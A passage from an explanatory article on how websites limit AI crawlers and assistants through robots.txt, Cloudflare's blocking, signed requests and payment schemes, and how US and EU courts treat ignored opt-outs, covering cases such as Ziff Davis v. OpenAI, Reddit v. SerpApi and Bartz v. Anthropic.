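A site that disallows both OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User gives up its place in ChatGPT's search results, since OpenAI says it honours the search refusal, but ChatGPT-User may still fetch its pages. Blocking AI crawlers can also reduce human visits. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School which found that news publishers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers through robots.txt.

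Reasonable arguments support treating an assistant like a browser. RFC 9309 sets rules for crawlers, which it calls automated clients, and does not mention fetches that a person triggers. Nobody expects the software that reads pages aloud to blind readers to consult robots.txt. If the file governed every program that fetches a page for one person, publishers could decide what software their readers may use.

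The comparison with a browser is weaker once the page has been fetched. Chen and colleagues asked OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's services about a page, then asked about a different detail of it from another customer's account. In every completed trial through the companies' APIs, the service answered the second customer from the stored page without visiting the site again. The ChatGPT and Claude apps also shared pages between users. A browser normally keeps a copy for its own user, so one person's request is a weak justification for answering other people's questions from the same fetch.

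Publishers have an older way to limit such reuse, a header called Cache-Control that sets how long a copy may be reused. OpenAI kept copies for about 30 minutes and xAI for a day or more, regardless of the header. Anthropic also ignored it until mid-October 2026, when it began fetching a new copy of the test sites' "no-store" pages for each question. Anthropic obeys robots.txt but still reuses copies of other pages across users, so obeying robots.txt and limiting reuse are separate issues.

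Server load, the problem that led Koster to propose robots.txt, is another argument against a broad exemption. Cloudflare reports that fetches triggered by questions to AI assistants grew more than fifteenfold on its network during 2025. When Chen and colleagues' server returned an error and asked fetchers to wait ten seconds, none waited and then retried. OpenAI retried too early after one kind of error, and Anthropic gave up. xAI kept sending overlapping requests, between 4 and 14 for a single question when the page was forbidden or missing.

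The publisher may get little in return. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a consent and payment protocol, cites a study of Google searches in which people clicked a source inside an AI summary in 1% of visits. The rate may differ for chatbots, since the study covered only summaries in search results, but 1% is far from the exchange that kept websites cooperating with search engines, in which sites provided pages and received visitors.

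These facts support a narrower exemption than the one OpenAI claims. It would apply only when a person supplies the address and the assistant uses the copy for no one else. An assistant that stores pages to answer other people does much of what a search engine does.

### Figures from companies that sell crawler controls

Much of the published data on crawler disobedience comes from companies that sell protection against it. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, produced a widely repeated figure of 15% for Europe. PPC Land described it in a headline as the share of AI page fetchers that reached disallowed addresses. This could mean 15% of the programs or 15% of their requests, and the two could differ greatly because one busy fetcher could make most of the requests.

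The figure also depends on whether visits by user-triggered fetchers count as violations. If TollBit counts every visit by ChatGPT-User to a closed page, OpenAI can answer that its policy allows those visits. TollBit's customers are publishers worried enough about AI crawlers to seek help, so their sites are a poor sample of the web.

A company with a commercial interest in a finding can still be right. DataDome, which sells bot protection, reported in 2025 that Grok's fetcher impersonated browsers, and Chen and colleagues later found the same behaviour on their own sites. AI companies also have a commercial interest in describing their crawlers as obedient. A seller's claim deserves more trust when it describes a test that others can repeat, as Cloudflare's did, than when it gives a rate calculated from private traffic.

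Outsiders can run some tests with little equipment. Search Engine World's *Do AI assistants actually respect your robots.txt?* describes giving each of twelve assistants a private web address and then reading the server logs. It calls the standard advice, that reputable AI companies declare their crawlers and respect robots.txt, "mostly wrong". That verdict is about assistants, so it doesn't contradict the good record of GPTBot and ClaudeBot, which collect training data.

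### From the fetch to the training corpus

Even if GPTBot stays away from the flood article, OpenAI could still have a copy from elsewhere, and the newspaper's log would look the same. Liu and colleagues note that a site's owner also cannot enforce or verify a company's promise to keep pages collected for AI search out of training. They also point to user-triggered fetchers as a route into training data. When ChatGPT fetches an article to answer a question, text from it can end up in the conversation, and OpenAI may train on users' conversations. The flood article could therefore reach a training corpus even if GPTBot obeyed the newspaper's refusal.

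None of these studies observed that step. Liu's, Kim's and Chen's teams all recorded requests at the server, and Chen's team also checked how the services used the pages when answering. Seiden and colleagues traced planted details into chatbots' replies, but they studied pages that chatbots retrieve when asked a question. To find out whether the flood article helped train a model, the newspaper would need the developer's records or a test of the model itself.

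## 2024–2026: Blocking, identity checks and payment

A website's server can refuse to send pages to a crawler, so the site's operator does not have to rely on voluntary compliance. Since 2024, Cloudflare and other network companies have made this kind of blocking easy for ordinary site owners. Newer tools check a crawler's identity or require payment before delivering any content.

Websites want these tools largely because many crawlers now send back few visitors in return for the pages they take. *terms.txt* collects Cloudflare's figures for how many pages a company's crawlers request for each visitor the company sends back. In one week of June 2025, Anthropic's ratio was about 70,900 to one. By July 2026 it had fallen below 2,000, while Google's was near five. Cloudflare sells such tools, so it has an interest in showing a large imbalance, and its figures do overstate the imbalance because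 visits from phone apps often carry no record of where the visitor came from. But unrecorded visits would have to outnumber recorded ones by hundreds to one to close the gap between Anthropic and Google.

### Refusing a request at the server

In the simplest form of blocking, the server checks each request for a crawler name such as GPTBot and, if it finds one, returns an error instead of the page. This stops crawlers that use their real names, but it can't verify who sent a request because names are easy to fake.

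Checking the IP address is a stronger test of identity. If the address is on OpenAI's published list, the request almost certainly came from OpenAI's machines, though the match doesn't show why OpenAI wants the page. A company that sends requests from unlisted addresses escapes the check.

More than 20% of the web uses Cloudflare, which receives each request before the website does. According to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*, its blocks cover both "Verified" bots, whose operators have identified themselves to the company, and unverified bots classified the same way. Judging visitors by their behaviour can catch a disguised crawler, but it relies on inference and will sometimes be wrong.

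*Declare your AIndependence* (Bocharov, Vargas and colleagues) introduced a one-click block on AI crawlers for all Cloudflare customers in July 2024. In a press release a year later, Cloudflare (2025) dated the feature to September 2024 and reported that more than a million customers had chosen it. Cloudflare also announced that it would now block AI crawlers "by default", but the policy it described was milder, since it would ask the owner of each new domain whether to allow them.

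### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth replaces the list of addresses with a cryptographic signature. A crawler's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other in a directory on its website. The crawler signs each request with the secret key and adds a header with the public key's location. The server fetches the public key, usually once, and checks the signature. In Cloudflare's published example, each signature expires after an hour and contains a one-time value, so a server can reject a copied request.

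A valid signature shows that the sender holds the secret key belonging to a particular website. This largely prevents scrapers from impersonating an honest crawler, provided that the crawler signs all its requests and the server rejects unsigned requests that use its name. Signatures don't help a server detect a crawler that poses as a browser and doesn't sign, and they don't show why a crawler wants a page. An operator can also sign a statement of purpose, but the signature only proves who made the statement.

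An IETF working group adopted the protocol as a draft on 1 September 2026. The draft does not cover permissions or define a vocabulary for purposes, so a site still needs its own rules on which identified visitors to admit.

### Payment before delivery

Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) described a system that uses signed requests to let sites charge crawlers. If the newspaper sets a price of one cent and a registered crawler requests the flood article, Cloudflare replies with code 402, "Payment Required", and the price. The crawler can repeat the request with a header accepting that price, or it can include a maximum price in its first request. Cloudflare then delivers the page, records the charge, bills the crawler's operator and pays the newspaper. A crawler without an account gets the 402 every time, so it is effectively blocked, though its operator could still negotiate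 access.

A paid request leaves a better record than an ordinary log entry because it ties a particular fetch to a customer with a billing account. But the newspaper could set only one price for its whole site, and the payment headers didn't specify how the content would be used, so a crawler's operator paid the same one cent whether it wanted to index the article or train on it.

Cloudflare began pay per crawl as a private test, and within a year it was changing what it charged for. In *Making AI search smarter*, Conroy argued in July 2026 that crawling is a crude measure of value, since a crawler might fetch a page once for use in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly for none. Under the replacement, Pay Per Use, the search company Ceramic.ai would pay publishers when their content appears in its results, and You.com would let AI agents buy individual pieces of premium content. Conroy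 called this an experiment with "top AI companies", but he named only these two, and neither is a large model developer.

Paying for appearances makes sense for search but works poorly for training, because a model trained on the flood article may never produce anything that counts as an appearance of it.

### Content Signals and Really Simple Licensing

In September 2025, Cloudflare (2025) introduced Content Signals, the usage preferences that Shoptet later added to its shops' files. They cover three uses: "search" means an index with links and short excerpts, "ai-input" means feeding a page to a model to answer a question, and "ai-train" means training or fine-tuning. A site can answer yes or no to each, or omit it to express no preference.

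Cloudflare added "search=yes, ai-train=no" to more than 3.8 million domains whose owners already used its managed robots.txt. It left out ai-input because it did not know what those owners wanted. It also wrote explanatory text for the file, stating that visitors accept the signals as a condition of access and that any refusal they express reserves rights under European copyright law. Crawlers skip this text because it is written as comments for human readers.

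Cloudflare acknowledged that the signals express preferences and that some companies might ignore them, and it advised customers to block crawlers as well. Few news publishers have adopted the format. *robots.txt — Content-Signal*, published by IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, found it on 21 of 502 publishers' sites.

Really Simple Licensing, launched the same month, adds payment terms. A line in robots.txt points to a separate file that lists the permitted uses and their terms, such as attribution, a subscription, or a fee per crawl or per answer. Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and Quora were among its first backers. A collective offers to negotiate for its members, much as music-rights societies do for songwriters, which could help a local newspaper too small to get its own deal with OpenAI. No large AI developer had agreed to pay under the standard when it launched. Reddit already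 had paid licences with Google and OpenAI, which it had negotiated privately the year before.

### The defaults planned for 15 September 2026

On 1 July 2026, Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* announced separate Cloudflare controls for search crawlers, training crawlers and agents (programs that act for a person in real time). From 15 September, new domains would block training crawlers and agents on pages with advertisements. A crawler used for both search and training would need permission under both settings, so a site that blocked training would also block Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot unless its owner opted out.

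This would have pressed Google to separate its crawlers, as Cloudflare had long urged, but at the expense of Cloudflare's own customers, who could have disappeared from Google Search. Cloudflare retreated before the deadline. On 21 August, Lee, in *Say it once*, replaced the planned defaults: owners who said they earned money from advertisements would start with a refusal of training, and other new sites would start with no blocks at all. Crawlers that combined search and training could keep visiting sites that refused training if their operators met four conditions. They had to:

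- respect a refusal of training in robots.txt;
- let sites opt out of AI summaries;
- report which pages were available for training, along with search figures;
- show publicly that refusing training did not harm a site's search results.

On 15 September, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presented this as a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Rijo's *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (2026) set out the resulting choices.

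| Training setting | Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot | Training-only crawlers, such as GPTBot |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Admitted | Admitted |
| Disallow AI Training | Admitted for search and asked not to train | Blocked |
| Block on pages with ads | Blocked on those pages | Blocked on those pages |
| Block | Blocked, including for search | Blocked |

The second setting is stricter with companies that use a separate crawler for training, as Cloudflare recommends. OpenAI and Anthropic do this, and Cloudflare blocks their training crawlers before they get the page. Google, Apple and Microsoft receive the page and promise not to train on it. Microsoft's promise was not yet complete, because Bing's support for the robots.txt rule was due only in early 2027. Rijo reports that 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training while fewer than 1% refuse search, so most owners probably prefer this arrangement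 to the July plan, even though it requires them to trust the three companies.

Cloudflare also began writing new customers' robots.txt files by default, to match their settings. Manic (2026) objects in *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point* that three settings cannot express a separate policy for each crawler. A newspaper that has licensed its articles to OpenAI but refuses everyone else would need such a policy. Lee answers that these customers can turn the feature off and write the file themselves.

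### terms.txt as an example of machine-readable terms

The terms.txt proposal, by the independent researcher Rajarshi Chowdhury, combines identity, purpose and price without requiring a company like Cloudflare in the middle. The newspaper might publish this file:

```
Path: /news/
Unsigned: allow
Purpose: search    allow   use=reference
Purpose: archive   allow   use=full
Purpose: train-ai  charge  0.01 USD/request

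Path: /archive/
Unsigned: challenge
Purpose: train-ai  deny
```

A crawler collecting the flood article for training signs its request with Web Bot Auth and includes "train-ai" in the signed part. The newspaper's server checks the signature, finds the rule for /news/ and requires a one-cent payment. Once the crawler presents a valid payment voucher, the server sends the article with a signed receipt that records the operator, stated purpose, path, time and version of the terms. The server also adds the receipt to a log in which each entry depends on the one before, so nobody can alter an old entry without detection.

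A receipt would keep the terms with the details of the fetch, which a WARC record does not do. The newspaper and the developer would then have the same evidence of what the newspaper had allowed that day.

Chowdhury's prototype added between 0.20 and 0.65 milliseconds to each signed request that the server fulfilled, so processing time is unlikely to be the obstacle, although he tested it on a single machine and not with real crawlers. The harder problem is that developers have to want to take part, as ACAP found with search engines. In the example, a crawler can also easily avoid paying for the article by leaving out its signature, because "Unsigned: allow" keeps /news/ open to ordinary readers. The newspaper would have to block such a crawler by other means.

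### Dependence on a few gatekeepers

Lee and Becker warn that a bot that abuses a site's stated limits on use will lose its Verified status, and with it access to sites across Cloudflare's network. They call this "a deterrent with teeth", and it is a heavier penalty than any robots.txt carried because one company controls access to so many sites. Cloudflare also identifies the offenders, publishes the figures on their conduct and handles the payments. It can make mistakes, as Perplexity said it had in 2025, and Lee and Becker describe no independent appeal. Cloudflare announced one set of defaults for new sites in July 2026 and another in August, and no standards body or regulator had a say in either.

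Supporters answer that most publishers could not do this work alone. In Cloudflare's 2025 announcement, Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, said that large sites can afford to detect crawlers or negotiate licences, but most creators can't. Cloudflare offers its controls on free plans, and anyone may copy its Content Signals text. These are good reasons for a small newspaper to use Cloudflare, but they don't make it easier for a crawler's operator to challenge a wrong decision. A publisher that wants the same protection elsewhere also has to find another network company or build the tools itself.

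### Archives, researchers and small developers

Blocking can also stop visitors that publishers don't object to. Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default on sites that use its basic bot protection, so a doctoral student with a new crawler may have to register before collecting anything. Cloudflare classifies bots by eleven behaviours, which include search-engine marketing and price scraping but not archiving or academic research. Its rules also bar bots that reproduce content in full from Verified status. Read literally, that would exclude the Wayback Machine, whose purpose is to reproduce pages, though Cloudflare may make exceptions.

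Small developers suffer too, because they can seldom pay for licences. Cloudflare itself wrote in 2025 that locking content away would put newer AI companies at an unfair disadvantage. Lee and Becker concede that their system of trust may not extend beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable".

In reply to this kind of worry, Chowdhury argues that the web is already closing, and that publishers shut out researchers because their tools cannot tell a research crawler from a commercial one. His format has separate purposes for archives and research, so a site can admit both while charging for training. This would help where an editor writes the rules. But site owners rarely change a default, as Lawenda found with Shoptet's shops, so the effect on researchers would depend mostly on the templates that Cloudflare and the hosting platforms provide. A commercial scraper could also claim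 to be doing research.

### After the page is delivered

All of these tools act on a visitor's request to a server, so they can't control what happens after the page is delivered. Suppose Googlebot fetches the flood article for Google Search, and Google later copies it into a training corpus. Google makes that copy on its own machines without sending the newspaper another request, so the newspaper has nothing to block, check or charge for. Chowdhury accepts this limit and leaves it to contracts to govern how a model uses a page. Courts will have to decide whether getting around a block is unlawful.

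The tools make some breaches easier to attribute. If a company signs a request giving search as its purpose and its product then reproduces the whole article, the newspaper can compare the signed request with the output. Training usually leaves no such visible evidence. Cloudflare's requirement that operators report which pages were available for training comes closest to providing it, but the operators write those reports themselves, and a page that was available for training was not necessarily used. A publisher cannot check the report against the training corpus, but it would have the operator's statement about a specific page, which a court or regulator with access to the developer's records could test.

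## 2000–2026: What American courts make of ignored instructions

No U.S. federal statute makes it unlawful to ignore robots.txt. Website operators who object to a crawler have therefore sued under older laws on property, contracts, computer crime and copyright. They have usually lost when the crawler had only ignored an instruction, and have done better when it strained a server or got past a working barrier. Copyright claims face a further difficulty, because an operator's refusal of permission matters little if training is lawful without it.

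### Trespass to servers

Bidder's Edge ran a website that let people compare auctions across several sites. In late 1999 its crawler visited eBay about 100,000 times a day, although eBay's robots.txt excluded it. When eBay blocked its IP addresses, Bidder's Edge switched to proxy servers, which relayed its requests from other addresses. eBay sued for trespass to chattels, an old claim for interfering with someone's movable property. In May 2000 a federal court in California ordered Bidder's Edge to stop.

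The crawler sent at most about 1.5% of the requests eBay received, so the court relied partly on what might happen if other companies sent crawlers too. In 2003 the California Supreme Court undercut that reasoning in Intel v. Hamidi, a case about unwanted emails, by holding that an electronic message is not a trespass if it neither damages a computer nor impairs its functioning. Under that test, a Disallow line helps to show that a crawler had no permission, but the site's owner still has to prove harm, which a single request for the flood article would not cause.

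Plaintiffs still sue for trespass to chattels. In a complaint against other companies, Reddit (2025) notes that it sued Anthropic in June 2025 on that claim and for breach of contract, unjust enrichment and unfair competition.

### Silence as a licence

Blake Field, a lawyer, posted 51 of his works on his own website and sued Google for offering stored copies through the "cached" links in its search results. He knew that a "no-archive" tag would have prevented this and chose not to use it. His robots.txt allowed every crawler. In 2006 a federal court in Nevada held that Field had given Google an implied licence, which is permission that a court infers from someone's conduct. The court also ruled for Google on other grounds, including fair use.

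In Field v. Google, the court inferred a licence from Field's failure to refuse, but only because he knew what Google did with pages and how to stop it. The newspaper that allowed CCBot in April 2019 had no comparable knowledge about AI training, so a developer would struggle to claim that its silence granted the same licence. A rule against GPTBot makes that claim even harder, which is one of the few clear legal effects of a robots.txt refusal in the United States.

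### Computer misuse

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act penalises access to a computer "without authorization". LinkedIn cited it in 2017 when it told hiQ Labs to stop scraping public LinkedIn profiles, which hiQ used to predict which employees might leave their jobs. LinkedIn's robots.txt also barred most bots. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with hiQ in 2019 and again in April 2022. It reasoned that the Act probably applies where a site requires authorisation, such as a password, and that a page open to everyone has no such requirement. The court was reviewing a temporary order, so it did not settle the point.

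hiQ still lost the wider fight. In November 2022 the trial court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the following month hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping the site.

### Contracts, and how copyright displaces them

LinkedIn's success suggests that operators should put their refusals in their terms of service, as many already do. But a crawler that never opens an account may not have agreed to those terms, and two cases against Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, show the limits of relying on them. In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out, and Meta dropped its suit soon afterwards.

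In May 2024 another judge in the same court, William Alsup, dismissed a similar suit by X, formerly Twitter. X's users own the copyright in their posts, and Alsup held that federal copyright law preempts, or displaces, state-law claims that would let X build its own system for controlling copies of them. X's claims about access to its servers also failed, because X had not plausibly alleged that the scraping harmed the servers.

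Appeals courts disagree about when copyright law preempts contract claims over copying. In 1996 the Seventh Circuit enforced a contract against copying uncopyrighted telephone listings, while in 2022 the Second Circuit held that copyright law preempted a lyrics website's contract claim against Google. A newspaper's terms may therefore be easier to enforce in Chicago than in New York, but even in Chicago the newspaper would have to show that the crawler's operator had accepted them.

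### Ziff Davis v. OpenAI

The most direct test of robots.txt came from Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, Mashable, IGN and more than 40 other titles and brands and publishes nearly two million articles a year, mostly without paywalls. Ziff Davis accused OpenAI of scraping its sites even though their robots.txt files disallowed GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler. According to Courthouse News, Ziff Davis said GPTBot's activity spiked on some sites after they blocked it this way.

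Ziff Davis relied on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law that forbids circumventing a "technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Congress had encryption and similar locks in mind. Under the statute, a measure controls access if, in its ordinary operation, it requires a person to apply information, such as a password, or a process or treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work.

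On 15 December 2025, Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, dismissed the claim in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* for two reasons. First, robots.txt does not control access, because a crawler needs no information or process to reach a page the file disallows. It can disregard the request, as a visitor might walk past a "keep off the grass" sign. Second, even if the file did control access, ignoring it would not be circumvention, which requires an act that disables or gets around a control, such as decrypting a file or breaking into a computer.

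Ziff Davis cited Healthcare Advocates, a 2007 case in which a Pennsylvania court had treated robots.txt as a technological measure. In that case the Wayback Machine's software read the file and withheld old pages from its users, so they could not get a page just by ignoring the file. Stein rightly distinguished the case on that basis. He also noted that the earlier court had warned against applying its finding to robots.txt generally.

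Ziff Davis tried again with a fuller complaint, alleging that reputable crawlers obey robots.txt by default, that OpenAI had encouraged publishers to rely on the file, and that OpenAI "affirmatively reconfigured its bot" to bypass it after employees found that compliance hindered their work. Three days after the first ruling, Stein refused to allow the amendment because it would not have changed the outcome. By Ziff Davis's own account, the file stops a crawler only if the crawler's maker has chosen to obey it, so it is a request rather than a technical barrier, even though most reputable companies comply.

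The allegation about reconfiguring GPTBot remains unproved. The crawler followed robots.txt on Liu and colleagues' test sites, but that is weak evidence about what happened at CNET. Stein rejected the circumvention claim even assuming the allegation was true.

The decision is hard to fault as a reading of the statute, and it agrees with RFC 9309, under which robots.txt rules do not authorise access. Its practical effect is less comfortable, because section 1201 does not protect publishers who trusted a published opt-out but might protect those who distrusted it and built a barrier. Stein did not decide whether OpenAI's instructions to publishers amounted to a promise. He found that copyright law preempted Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim because the claim was, in substance, about unauthorised copying.

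Ziff Davis's main copyright claims, over both the training of OpenAI's models and their output, continue in the consolidated litigation.

### Reddit, Google and a stronger barrier

Two suits against SerpApi, a company that sells scraped Google results, concern SearchGuard, a Google system that tries to block automated programs rather than only asking them to stay away. It uses CAPTCHAs and small tests that a browser must run to tell people from automated programs. Reddit sued SerpApi and Perplexity in October 2025, alleging that SerpApi evaded SearchGuard with proxies and false user agents and that Perplexity used the service to collect Reddit posts from Google's results. Reddit said it had published a test post that only Google's crawler could reach. It reported that the post's content appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours, according to Daring Fireball's *Reddit Files Lawsuit Accusing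 ‘Data Scraper’ Companies of Stealing Its Information* (2025).

On 31 July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer, in the same New York court as Stein, let most of Reddit's DMCA claims proceed. The defendants argued that SearchGuard could not control access to text any human visitor could read. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), he disagreed and compared SearchGuard to a facial-recognition door that opens for residents but not for others. Under this reasoning, a publisher can leave a page open to readers and still have a legally protected barrier against bots. He also found it plausible that Perplexity itself had circumvented the barrier, because it ran the queries and set their parameters. Buying the tool from a contractor therefore did not shield it at this stage.

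Google's own suit against SerpApi, over the same barrier, has failed twice. In July 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in California permanently dismissed the claims over results that contain no copyrighted content. For results that do, such as those with licensed photographs, Google had not shown that SearchGuard operated with the authority of the photographs' owners, according to PPC Land's *Google's SerpApi case forces its licensing deals into the open*. Google added licensing terms to its complaint in August, and the judge dismissed it again on 9 November. Schwartz (2026) points out in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that the judge did not rule that SerpApi's scraping was lawful.

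| Case | Barrier | Ruling on circumvention | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziff Davis v. OpenAI | robots.txt | Dismissed, and amendment refused | Copyright claims continue |
| Reddit v. SerpApi | SearchGuard | Most claims may proceed | No finding yet on the facts |
| Google v. SerpApi | SearchGuard | Dismissed twice | Google had until 30 November 2026 to amend or lose for good |

Reddit got further than Google because its complaint described agreements that restricted how Google could use Reddit's content and required protection against unauthorised access. A newspaper that blocks crawlers from its articles should have less trouble showing authority than Google did, since it usually owns the text. For a freelance photographer's picture, it might need the photographer's permission, although Engelmayer thought a broad permission to protect the work was enough.

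The judge dismissed one DMCA claim because SearchGuard limits who can reach the content but not what they do with it afterwards. Section 1201 has a separate provision for measures that restrict copying, and he refused to merge the two. Robots.txt likewise addresses fetching but not later use, and a stronger barrier to fetching would not change that.

Courts also disagree about whether circumvention is unlawful when it leads to no infringement. The Federal Circuit has required a connection between the two, while the Ninth Circuit has not. Engelmayer avoided the question because he thought Reddit had shown a connection. If a court requires a connection, and training is fair use, a developer could argue that circumventing a barrier to collect training data does not violate section 1201 either.

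### Why fair use weakens a refusal

American copyright law normally requires permission to copy a protected work, but fair use is an exception. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was taken, and the effect on the work's market. Courts call a use "transformative" if it gives the material a new purpose, and they are more likely to find such a use fair. An owner's refusal is not one of the four factors.

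Suppose OpenAI trains on the flood article after the newspaper has disallowed GPTBot. Under American copyright law, the Disallow line does not determine whether the training is infringement. OpenAI needed no permission if training is fair use. Otherwise, it needed permission even if the newspaper had written no rule, because a copyright owner does not have to opt out of infringement. The line could still count as evidence that a developer infringed knowingly, and a court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. In European law, by contrast, a refusal can remove the exception that would have allowed the copying.

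### Bartz and Kadrey

In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled in favour of training within days of each other. In Bartz v. Anthropic, three authors sued over books that Anthropic had collected for its Claude models. Alsup, who had dismissed X's suit the year before, held that training on the books was fair use, and so was scanning print books that Anthropic had bought. But he held that fair use did not excuse the copies of millions of books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate sites to build a permanent library.

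Alsup's distinction was more about how Anthropic acquired and kept its copies than how it trained on them, though summaries often shorten it to a rule that developers may train on purchased books but not on pirated ones. An author who had publicly refused AI training would have had no claim over a purchased, scanned copy.

The parties in *Bartz v. Anthropic* settled for $1.5 billion, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The fund covers roughly 500,000 works at about $3,000 each before deductions. Pawlak reports that claims covered 91.3% of the works and that the judge overruled all 53 objections (*Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*, 2026). Anthropic is paying in instalments, with the last due in September 2027. The agreement gives developers a strong financial reason to avoid pirate libraries, but it does not bind other courts and sets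 no price for training on lawfully obtained text.

The ruling in Kadrey v. Meta favored the developer for a different reason. Judge Vince Chhabria found Meta's training of its Llama models highly transformative, so the thirteen authors needed strong evidence that it would damage the market for their books. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) stresses that they had produced none. Chhabria suggested that other authors might win with better evidence, for instance that AI-generated books would flood the market and displace sales. In June 2026 the authors asked him for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. A claim that Meta distributed pirated books while downloading them was still pending that September.

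### The first appellate ruling

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, decided the first American appeal on AI training and fair use. Ross Intelligence had built a legal search tool using material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law. Before Ross built the tool, Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, had refused its request for a licence because Ross was a competitor. The court held that copyright protected the headnotes and that Ross's use was not fair.

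This comes close to a case about an ignored refusal, but the effect on the market mattered more. Ross's tool did much the same job as Westlaw. In April 2026 the same court found that UpCodes, a website that republishes building codes, was probably making fair use of standards it copied word for word. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the standards body had failed to prove harm to its market. Evidence of lost sales therefore looks much more useful to a newspaper than evidence that it refused permission.

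Commentators disagree about how much Ross helps newspapers. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, titled an analysis *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges emphasized that Ross's product did not generate text. A newspaper could use the ruling most easily against a chatbot whose answers replace visits to its articles. It would have more difficulty against a general model that rarely reproduces or competes with any particular article.

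### What lawsuits revealed about training data

Anthropic downloaded pirated books from at least three collections: Books3, Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror. Authors could not have learned this through their robots.txt files, because Anthropic did not get the books from their websites. The downloads came to light through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant records. The settlement covers only books from LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror, and the parties had to identify each book in order to pay its author. The resulting list is an unusually detailed record of which books Anthropic downloaded, but it does not show which ones a particular model was trained on.

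In its own court filings, Meta also described BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file usually upload parts of it to others, as a more efficient and reliable way to get the datasets. It said BitTorrent was the only way to get the books in bulk from Anna's Archive, another pirate collection. Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* that rightsholders then tried to make OpenAI and Anthropic reveal how they had torrented such collections, and that a magistrate judge refused to compel them.

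Even a developer required to disclose its training data may do so incompletely. In a separate dispute, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, that it had used to train its AI. The judge told Meta's lawyer in September 2026 that this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

Discovery is also expensive, and a case can be dismissed before reaching it. The judge in Google's suit against SerpApi has put discovery on hold until Google produces a valid complaint. Before a local newspaper could ask OpenAI whether the flood article was in the corpus, it would have to register its copyright, then pay lawyers and show enough grounds for suspicion to get past a motion to dismiss. Much of what it learned might stay under seal. For example, Ziff Davis's account of what OpenAI's employees said about robots.txt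 is public only in a redacted version.

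## 2019–2026: European law gives the opt-out legal force

In the European Union, unlike in the United States, a Disallow line against GPTBot can determine whether OpenAI may legally train on the flood article. A 2019 directive lets companies copy web pages for automated analysis unless the rightholder has objected, and the AI Act of 2024 requires developers to have a policy for finding and respecting such objections. European courts still disagree about what form an objection must take.

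### Who may mine text and data

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) created two copyright exceptions that allow copying for text and data mining without the rightholder's permission. It defines text and data mining as any automated analysis of digital material that generates information, such as patterns or trends.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone, including companies |
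| Purpose | Scientific research | Any text and data mining |
| Lawful access to the material | Required | Required |
| Can the rightholder refuse? | No | Yes |

In the EU, a university with lawful access to the flood article can mine it for research regardless of what the newspaper writes in its robots.txt or terms of service. This limits the harm to academic research that Longpre and colleagues feared from websites' refusals. A developer can't simply route its crawling through a laboratory it controls, because an institute doesn't count as a research organisation if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to its results.

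A commercial developer has to rely on Article 4. Suppose a company in Paris copies the flood article into a training corpus. It needs the newspaper's permission unless an exception applies. Article 4 provides an exception if the page was lawfully accessible, and the company may then keep the copy for as long as the mining requires. But the exception does not apply if the newspaper has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for material online. This is called a rights reservation, and it means the company needs a licence.

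Article 4 exempts acts of copying, and a page may be copied several times before training. CCBot copied the flood article in April 2019, when the newspaper had not objected. If the Paris company downloads C4 in 2024, it makes another copy, and by then the newspaper has a rule against AI crawlers. The newspaper can argue that its reservation applies to the new copy. Article 4 does not specify when a reservation must exist, so the question is unsettled, but without Article 4 the newspaper could not make this argument from its robots.txt file alone.

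The directive predates ChatGPT, and some rightholders doubt that its drafters had generative AI in mind. But EU courts have consistently treated AI training as a form of text and data mining, according to *LAION Round 2* (2025), an analysis by the European digital-policy group Open Future. The courts have found it harder to decide what counts as a valid opt-out.

### Can a machine read terms of service?

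A recital in the directive's explanatory preamble lists a website's terms and conditions among the machine-readable ways to reserve rights. Lawyers usually write those terms in prose for people. Whether that prose counts as machine-readable affects a great deal of text, because websites restrict crawling and AI use far more often in their terms than in robots.txt.

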